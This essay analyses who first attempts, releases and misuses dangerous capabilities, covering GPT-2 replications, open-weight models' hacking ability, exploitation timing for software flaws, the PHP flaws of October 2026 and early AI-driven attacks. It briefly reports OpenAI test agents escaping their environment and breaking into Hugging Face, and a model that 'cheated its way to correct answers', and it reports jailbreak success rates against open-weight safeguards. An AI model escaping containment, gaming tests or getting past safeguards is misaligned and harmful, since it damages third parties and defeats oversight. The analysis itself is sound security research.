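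### Two student copies

In June, Leahy described his work in a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used this type of model or hardware before. The project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost him €600 to €800. The most expensive part was about a week of training on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, which a Google programme for researchers lent him for free without asking for formal qualifications.

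He said he would release the model on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", which made release the default. Several people discussed the release with him, OpenAI helped him evaluate the model, and before July 1 he announced that he would not release it.

By then he knew that his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* he gave its perplexity on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

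| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He admitted that his first measurements were flawed and that his samples came from a half-trained version. He wrote that he had rushed them out after getting "cold feet" about what he had made.

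By his own account, learning that the model was bad made him more inclined to release it, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. That complicates the cynical view that he gave up very little by withholding it. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message. He called the decision mostly symbolic, a way to make cooperation the default before somebody succeeded.

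He withheld only this model. He had already published his code and another copy of GPT-2. That copy was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version, and he described it as technically the largest GPT-2 model then publicly available.

The Brown students reached the opposite conclusion about release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could protect the public only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and noted that two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it by adapting another team's code. The same Google programme provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Since many others could also copy GPT-2, they thought that withholding their version would achieve little, while releasing it would help researchers counter machine-written text.

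Leahy and the team of Gokaslan and Cohen both tried to reproduce GPT-2, and their views on release decided which copy the public got first. Who made the first attempt is less clear. Leahy was ahead if a copy only has to match GPT-2's size, but Gokaslan and Cohen were the first on record if it has to match GPT-2's performance. Neither group had much money or experience, so who could try depended more on Google's loan of computing power than on skill.

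The two groups also differed in their contact with OpenAI. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers and failed. They wanted technical details rather than advice about whether to release, so a conversation might not have changed their minds. But Leahy's change of mind is an example of the simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse, in which people share their reasoning before anyone acts.

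### How well the curse fits

The case fits the unilateralist's curse. Several groups could have released a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one release was enough to make such a model public, and the group that viewed release most favourably went ahead. All the groups cited the common good in their reasons.

The more groups that can copy a withheld model, the more likely it is that at least one will release its copy. Suppose each group able to copy GPT-2 had a 10% chance of judging release to be wise, independently of the others. With two such groups, the chance that at least one would release a copy is 19%. With twenty, it is 88%. Gokaslan and colleagues believed the number of groups was "overwhelming". If so, their release only made a copy available sooner. But when there are many groups, each can make this argument, and if they all act on it, a copy will be released even if most of them would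 have preferred otherwise.

For the outcome to count as a curse, the release must also have done more harm than good, and there is little sign that it did. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. One group of its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this was a demonstration rather than actual misuse. Another had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and the small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Other developers had also released larger models since August.

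The students' work may even have helped the defence. To train their copy, they assembled OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, the collection was instrumental in developing RoBERTa, a Facebook model. OpenAI built its detector for GPT-2's writing on RoBERTa. This favours sharing the data, though not necessarily the model.

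On this evidence, the most optimistic group went first and was roughly right. Leahy's restraint delayed the first public copy by two months at most, and OpenAI released the original less than three months after the students released their copy. The case supports the selection effect for first releases but provides little evidence about how much harm the effect causes, because a model that writes plausible paragraphs was not dangerous enough to test that.

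### How far behind are open-weight models?

Students can no longer reproduce the best models on borrowed computers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as GPT-2. Most of the groups that catch up with frontier developers are now other companies, and hacking is the capability that causes the most concern.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

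The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

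The other kind of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

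The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks. A model's progress through a network also doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the gap may be slightly smaller than measured. The evidence that the gap is narrowing is thin, since it rests on two models and the old and new ranges overlap.

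The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but that its overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. More recently, the research group Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

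| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The later model has the longer lag on combined hacking tests, which is another reason to doubt that the gap is steadily closing. But the two indexes use different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

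All these figures compare release dates. Closed developers have their models for some time before release, so the lag between first attempts may be longer. Opus 4.6 was also on sale to the public, and how soon others match a withheld model is a separate question. AISI warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match two much stronger models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

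On some measures, the first developer to match the withheld model was therefore another leading developer, OpenAI, in the same month. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Mythos Preview was clearly better on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, scoring 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic announced its model, so this was parallel development rather than a response to the withholding. Budgets explain much of it, as the performance effect predicts.

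### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 in June, a day after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that the company called for "radical openness" and said a few companies should not monopolise advanced AI that they can withdraw at any moment. The company also had commercial reasons for openness. It had listed its shares in January, and a popular open-weight model attracts customers to its paid service.

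Z.ai published no test results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found the safeguards inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But when they asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks.

Z.ai took a different approach with its next model, GLM-5.3, announcing on August 14 that it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and attacking software flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could test the model in controlled settings while the company strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

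The company also promised to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

The delay did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model. Z.ai published its weights under a permissive licence while the main model's were still on hold, as the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Anthropic later found that Flash could assemble a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated French news summary.

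Anthropic published its test of GLM-5.3 on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

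Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions were justified, but other tests support the same conclusion. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

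Irregular also found that, in tests where the model had to find flaws planted in public code, about 80% of the successful runs examined drew on code the model had memorised. A high score on these tests may therefore partly reflect the training data. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look longer or shorter.

Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. This is close to the 57.2% that CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview, although the two organisations ran the test separately. Between four and five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, Z.ai had come close to its score and put GLM-5.3's weights online. By August, however, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.5%.

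### Less cautious, or only later?

Followers can release a capability with fewer restrictions than the leaders did when it was new, as Z.ai has done. Anthropic sold access to Opus 4.6 but kept the weights, while Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar hacking ability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, while Z.ai put a nearly comparable model online after two weeks.

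Z.ai's lower caution is one explanation for its release of GLM-5.2, but releasing later also changes the decision. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for four months by then, so the release added less to what attackers could already do than it would have in February. Gokaslan and Cohen used a similar argument in 2019. The rewards also differ, because a company that is behind can win users by publishing its weights, whereas Anthropic would be giving away its main product. A company in the lead would therefore keep its weights private even if it were purely selfish.

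The weak safeguards are harder to explain by timing, because a follower can learn from what the leaders have done. But Z.ai had less reason than Anthropic to invest in safeguards, since hobbyists can strip them from an open-weight model soon after release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, behaved in much the same way with Kimi K3, which it launched on July 16 with plans to publish the weights within eleven days. British and American government testers examined the model in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 successes.

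Z.ai seems to have become more careful as its models became more dangerous. In June it published no hacking results, but in August it announced the capability, let partners test it and waited before releasing the model. It evidently saw the risk, and it argued that defenders needed open models too. It differed most from Anthropic in how carefully it shared the model. The two-week head start it gave defenders was short compared with the months they had with Mythos Preview, when they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

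Leading developers can be careless too. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. OpenAI had been more careful than Z.ai about sharing its models, but in this case its own testing harmed another company.

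The pattern resembles the GPT-2 case. Four closed models had already completed AISI's simulated network attack when Kimi K3 managed it once in ten attempts. Their developers could have published weights with this capability earlier, but none had. The first to do so was a company that viewed openness more favourably and had more to gain from it. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis for first releases, but the company's views and its potential gains both favoured release, so the case can't show which mattered more. A better test would be a developer that takes the lead in hacking ability while still committed to publishing its weights.

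It is uncertain how much the followers' releases help criminals. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said attackers no longer need to buy jailbreaks or criminal chatbots, because they can download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools. Another researcher told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found so far was not very good, and that the skill needed to use AI for much larger-scale attacks "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

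## In computer security, do attackers or defenders go first?

Computer security has better records of who went first than jailbreaking or safeguard removal does. When someone reports a software flaw, it normally gets a number and a publication date in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Security companies and government agencies also record when they first see attackers using the flaw. Anyone can compare the two dates for hundreds of flaws a year.

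First attempts, first releases and first harmful uses all have close equivalents in computer security. An attempt is finding a flaw and building a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of an attack. A release is publishing the details, and a harmful use is breaking into someone's system. Comparing defenders with attackers also holds ability roughly constant, because researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed need much the same skills as attackers who want to exploit them.

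### How soon attackers use a flaw

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the flaw was published, compared with 23.6% in 2024. Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, repeated the count for the first half of 2026 in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and found 495 flaws, of which attackers had used 23.4% by the day of publication.

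| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

Attackers used fewer of the flaws by the day of publication in 2026 than in 2025, but more in the following month. They used 38% of the 2025 flaws and 39% of the 2026 flaws within 31 days of publication, so they were about as quick to start. The median delay still fell from 120 days to 80, partly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old when attackers first used them.

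The 29% could be higher or lower than the share of flaws that attackers found before anyone else. It could be too high because researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw in private and wait for a fix before publishing, so they may have known about it for months by the time an attacker uses it. An attacker can also read about a flaw and use it the day it is published. Garrity notes that attacks on that day don't always involve a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The figure could also be too low, since attackers may have used some of the other 71% before publication without anyone noticing.

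*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, found that the first attack came a mean of about seven days before the patch was released (Kutscher, 2026).

A few attacks long before the patch can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after it. Suppose attackers use three flaws 70 days before their patches and seven flaws 20 days after. The mean is (3 × −70 + 7 × 20)/10 = −7 days, but only 30% of the attacks come before the patch, and the median attack comes 20 days after it.

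The two companies must also be counting different sets of flaws. Even if attackers had used the top-row flaws in the 2025 column on the day of publication, and every other flaw in that column on the earliest day its row allows, the mean delay would still be more than 320 days. The mean would fall to −7 only if attackers had used the top-row flaws more than three years before publication, on average.

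Mandiant's figures come from investigations of break-ins, and Kutscher connects the −7 days with espionage groups that attack network equipment such as routers. VulnCheck covers a much wider range of attacks, and a third of the flaws it counted in the first half of 2026 were in programs for running websites. Both figures can be right if a few attackers go first because they are skilled enough to find valuable flaws themselves, while many more wait for someone else to publish them.

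### Attackers ignore most flaws

These percentages leave out the flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, which are the great majority. VulnCheck also reports that the number of newly attacked flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, which implies about 35,000 published flaws. The 116 that attackers used by the day of publication are 23% of the attacked flaws but only about 0.3% of the published ones.

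The 23% could be misread as the share of all flaws that attackers reached first. But the 0.3% understates how often attackers go first, because many published flaws are so minor that no attacker would want them. The fairest denominator would be the flaws worth attacking, which requires a judgement about each one.

The 1.4% also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will eventually use a given flaw, because many of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years and attackers may take years to reach the newest ones. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, mainly because people are publishing flaws much faster. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly attacked flaws rose 10%.

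AI tools helped find some of these flaws. VulnCheck compared its list with 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI assistance, and there was evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%) and no known attacks on the other 1,047. At the overall ratio of 1.4%, we would expect 15 to have been attacked. With numbers this small, chance could easily have produced 10 or 20, so the data can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

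Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, has produced far more findings. Anthropic reported 23,019, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published flaws and knew of attacks on just one. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that people have exaggerated the importance of AI-assisted discovery.

The same numbers would appear if defenders were well ahead but weren't publishing what they found. A finding may turn out to be a duplicate or a false alarm, and a real flaw normally stays secret until the software's maker has a fix. VulnCheck also couldn't have matched an attack to any of the 22,893 findings without a published entry. But more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline, so the normal wait for a fix can't explain every unpublished finding.

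VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, two months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Until then, the defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a stronger tool than most attackers could get. The low number of attacks may therefore reflect who had access to the best models, and is a poor guide to what happens once attackers can download similar ones.

### How often two people find the same flaw

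Defenders lose their head start if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders find and disclose roughly 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, including many in web browsers and Android phones, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

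The estimates may differ because the two collections were assembled differently. People who keep zero-days for their own use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas many researchers examine popular browsers at the same time and report their findings to the same place.

Suppose a researcher keeps a flaw secret for 71 days while the software's maker prepares a fix. If other people find the same flaw at a constant rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone does so in that time is about 1%. At 20% a year, it is about 4%. Either way, waiting carries only a small risk that an attacker will find the flaw before the fix is ready.

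Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws, and these models may have made rediscovery more common. If many people ask the same few models to examine the same program, they are likely to find some of the same flaws, and a researcher's head start then depends more on asking first than on rare skill.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. PHP is a programming language that more than 70% of websites use, by some estimates.

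The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a PHP developer noticed the first signs of it. At the time, nobody knew how to turn it into a working attack, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack that used it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24.

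A fourth company, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, found the flaw in October. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same flaw that night with its own tools and a frontier AI model, using only a basic request to look for serious flaws.

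This is far more rediscovery than the 1% to 4% the older rates would suggest for those 71 days. But the finders were not a random sample of people looking for flaws. Calif was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, so two of them were connected, and Chainguard had a tip about where to look. The PHP case is also famous because the flaw was so serious, which gave many people a reason to look. The case shows that rediscovery can now be very fast, but not how common it is.

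The first signs of attackers came the next day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and says mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

An attempted attack may fail, and a researcher testing which servers are vulnerable can look like a criminal. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said that the reports before the release were only of probing and attempted attacks. But if a database counts the October 17 attempt, it will list the flaw as one that attackers used before publication, even though researchers had reported it 67 days earlier.

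The secret came out partly through the researchers themselves. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working. Calif deleted the video, but copies were already circulating and helped others develop their own attacks. Like the New York University team, Calif did the work for protective reasons and accidentally released some of it.

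Close to 100 companies had agreed to wait for a coordinated release, but Chainguard deliberately published its fixed packages more than six hours early. Attackers could then work out the flaw by studying the fix, which most PHP users were still waiting for. Lorenc said he acted because the flaw was easy to find, much of the information was already public and other companies had confirmed attacks. Adermann disputed the last point and said Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team.

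This closely matches the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 companies had only a 2% chance of deciding that an early release was wise, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. Lorenc was trying to protect people and had discussed the decision with several other researchers, so it is stronger evidence of a different estimate of the danger than of indifference to harm.

It is also unclear whether the early release did much damage. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), based on the company's network of decoy servers, records the first related activity 55 minutes after Chainguard published. But the details had begun to leak the day before, so the timing may be a coincidence. GreyNoise first saw an attack succeed against one of its servers on October 28, a week after everyone could install the fix. By then it had recorded about 209,000 attempts, and the two that succeeded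 came from the same internet address.

Attacks on real victims followed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers obtained password data from a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) describes a security company's claim that suspected Chinese attackers broke into servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw, which most people could not do with a published proof of concept.

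Researchers therefore found these flaws about two months before the first known attempt to exploit them, and skilled attackers followed within days of the leak.

### Who carried out the first AI-driven attacks

The order is less clear for attacks in which an AI model does much of the work. In August 2025 ESET named the New York University ransomware prototype PromptLock without knowing where it came from. ESET had not seen the program in a real attack and thought it might be a proof of concept or unfinished work. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the prototype came from two days after announcing it. During those two days, anyone listing the first AI-driven attacks would probably have attributed the academic researchers' prototype to an unknown criminal.

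Anthropic's report on the criminal who used Claude for extortion appeared in the same week. The public dates don't show who started first, because the criminal must have begun before Anthropic wrote about it and the researchers must have begun before ESET found their program.

A security company, and later perhaps a government, was ahead of both with a simpler kind of attack. In 2023 the company, HYAS, demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that used an AI model while it was running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described similar malware, which got commands from an AI model, and linked it to hackers who work for Russian military intelligence.

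In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Earlier that year, a team at Carnegie Mellon University had shown that AI models with specially built tools could carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. The spies' task was harder because they had to get past real defences.

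Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a zero-day attack that Google believes criminals developed with AI, the first such attack it had identified. The attack bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool but still required a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google may have stopped them by finding the flaw and reporting it to the tool's maker.

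Google's evidence that AI was involved comes mainly from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, so its conclusion is plausible but not certain. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the attack, and quotes a Google analyst who thinks there are probably many more AI-developed zero-days that nobody has traced.

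Researchers had a long lead in using AI to find unknown flaws. In November 2024, 18 months before its report on the criminals, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in the database software SQLite. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate step, so researchers' lead in doing that may have been shorter.

Someone can be the first to cause a kind of harm without intending to. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by accident in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

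States have continued to adopt these tools. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent break-ins at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. But Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and system failures.

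### Do researchers demonstrate first and attackers use first?

In most of the cases, skilled researchers show that something is possible, and criminals or states are the first to harm people with it.

| Capability | Early demonstration | First known use by attackers | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that consults an AI model | HYAS, 2023 | Russian-linked hackers, July 2025 | Researchers, by about two years |
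| Finding unknown flaws with AI | Google, November 2024 | Criminals, May 2026 | Researchers, by about 18 months |
| Multi-stage break-ins run largely by AI | Carnegie Mellon, January 2025 | A criminal, by August 2025 | Researchers, by several months |
| Extortion run largely by AI | New York University, August 2025 | A criminal, by August 2025 | Too close to tell |
| Attacking the PHP flaws | Calif and OpenAI, August 2026 | Unknown attackers, October 2026 | Researchers, by about two months |

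The third and fourth rows include the same criminal. Researchers are clearly ahead if the capability is defined as breaking into a network, but not if it is defined as the whole crime, from the break-in to the ransom note. The evidence from the Chinese-linked campaign is similarly mixed. It came months after the Carnegie Mellon work, but Anthropic detected it only a few weeks after PromptLock became public, so PromptLock probably did not inspire it.

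The dates somewhat bias the comparison towards researchers going first, because researchers announce their work when it is ready, whereas an attack is dated only when someone detects it. A detection delay of a few weeks wouldn't change the order in the first two rows, but a delay of several months could reverse it in the third.

If the pattern is real, it counts against the strong form of the hypothesis for first attempts in security. Most people who made the earliest known attempts worked for universities, security companies or AI developers, and many reported what they found. They had the skills and the incentive to try new methods, whereas criminals have little reason to do so while the old ones still work.

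The weak form is harder to judge because nobody knows how many capable attackers there are. Also, the VulnCheck data show when attackers used a flaw, not when they found it.

Some attackers depend on work that defenders have published. The Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. Researchers who publish a proof of concept help defenders test their systems, but they also save groups like APT45 some work.

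Criminals also divide the work among themselves. In 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers used access from an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024. Often one group breaks in and hands over access to another, which then demands the ransom. The first group to enter a company's network may therefore not be the one that does the most harm there.

The attackers who use a new capability first aren't necessarily careless, either. In Mandiant's data, espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Spies who stay hidden that long must handle their tools with great care.

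## How far can the record of known firsts be trusted?

In 2005 someone built a program that slips small errors into the results of engineering and physics software. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes it as the first sabotage operation of its kind, at least five years older than Stuxnet, the computer worm known for attacking industrial equipment. A copy had been on VirusTotal for nearly ten years, where only one scanner flagged it. The researchers recognised its importance partly because its name appeared in a 2017 leak of US National Security Agency material.

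The program looks like the work of a state, which had no reason to announce it. Before 2026, any list of the first acts of software sabotage would have left it out, and something older may still be missing. The record of AI firsts has the same problem. Researchers publish their work, while criminals, states and some companies conceal theirs, so the known first movers are not a fair sample of the real ones.

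### What concealment does to the count

Suppose that group g makes a share a_g of all first attempts, and that a fraction k_g of those attempts become known. The group's share of the known first attempts is then:

Observed share of g = a_g k_g / (a_1 k_1 + a_2 k_2 + …)

Suppose researchers and covert actors each make half of all first attempts, and 80% of the researchers' attempts become known but only 10% of the covert actors' do. Known attempts by researchers would then be 40% of all first attempts (0.5 × 0.8), and known attempts by covert actors would be 5% (0.5 × 0.1). Researchers would appear to make about 89% of first attempts (0.40/0.45).

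A hidden first attempt also leaves no noticeable gap in the record, because the first person to go public gets the credit. In the example, only 45% of first attempts become known. If other people keep trying at the same rates, 55% of the recorded firsts will be second or later attempts.

Some harmful acts are easier to notice than careful ones, which creates the opposite bias. In November 2026 Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that their tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces. When a developer tries the same thing on its own isolated machines, there is no victim to complain, and the developer may never mention it. If developers made half of all first attempts in private and announced 5% of them, while attackers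 made the other half and 40% of theirs came to light, attackers would appear to make 89% of first attempts.

The direction of the error depends on who conceals their work. In computer security, the record probably exaggerates the lead of researchers over states. With open-weight models, it probably exaggerates the role of people who see little danger, because they upload what they make, while a worried researcher may remove a model's safeguards for one experiment and then delete it. These errors would make the hypothesis that the least cautious go first look weaker than it is in computer security and stronger than it is with open-weight models.

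### Estimating what nobody reported

Investigators occasionally see directly what goes unreported. FBI agents spent seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang. The bureau's director estimated that only 20% of the gang's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement (Axios, *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*, 2023).

When there is no complete record, statisticians can estimate the total number of cases with capture-recapture, a method from biology. Suppose a biologist marks 100 fish in a lake and later catches 50, of which 10 are marked. This suggests that about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 500. The same method works with two lists of cases. If one list has n₁ entries, the other has n₂, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

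In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They compared police reports, the cases of one firm that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs expose victims who refuse to pay. For companies with more than 250 employees, the police had 48 attacks, the gangs' sites had 19, and 10 were on both lists. The simple formula gives a total of about 91. The researchers' own model gives 138. It uses all three lists and allows for links between them, since a company that pays for help may also be more likely to call the police.

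For large and medium companies together, 145 attacks were on at least one list, and the model estimates that another 211 were on none. Someone with all three lists would therefore have seen only about 41% of these attacks. This figure is approximate, because other versions of the model give between 72 and 169 unseen attacks on large companies. The estimate for small companies was too uncertain to use.

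Old data can also reveal attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched the download records of 11 million computers for programs that the security company Symantec later identified as attacks. They found 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before public disclosure, and nobody had previously recognised 11 of them as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one for two and a half years. Most were easy to miss because 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

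Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days over the same four years. If that list includes all seven of the flaws that were already known, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 110 (43 × 18 / 7), and the two lists together contain 54 of them. The real total may be lower, because the search could not detect some kinds of attack, including many that work through web pages, and two lists that cover different kinds of attack overlap less than chance would predict.

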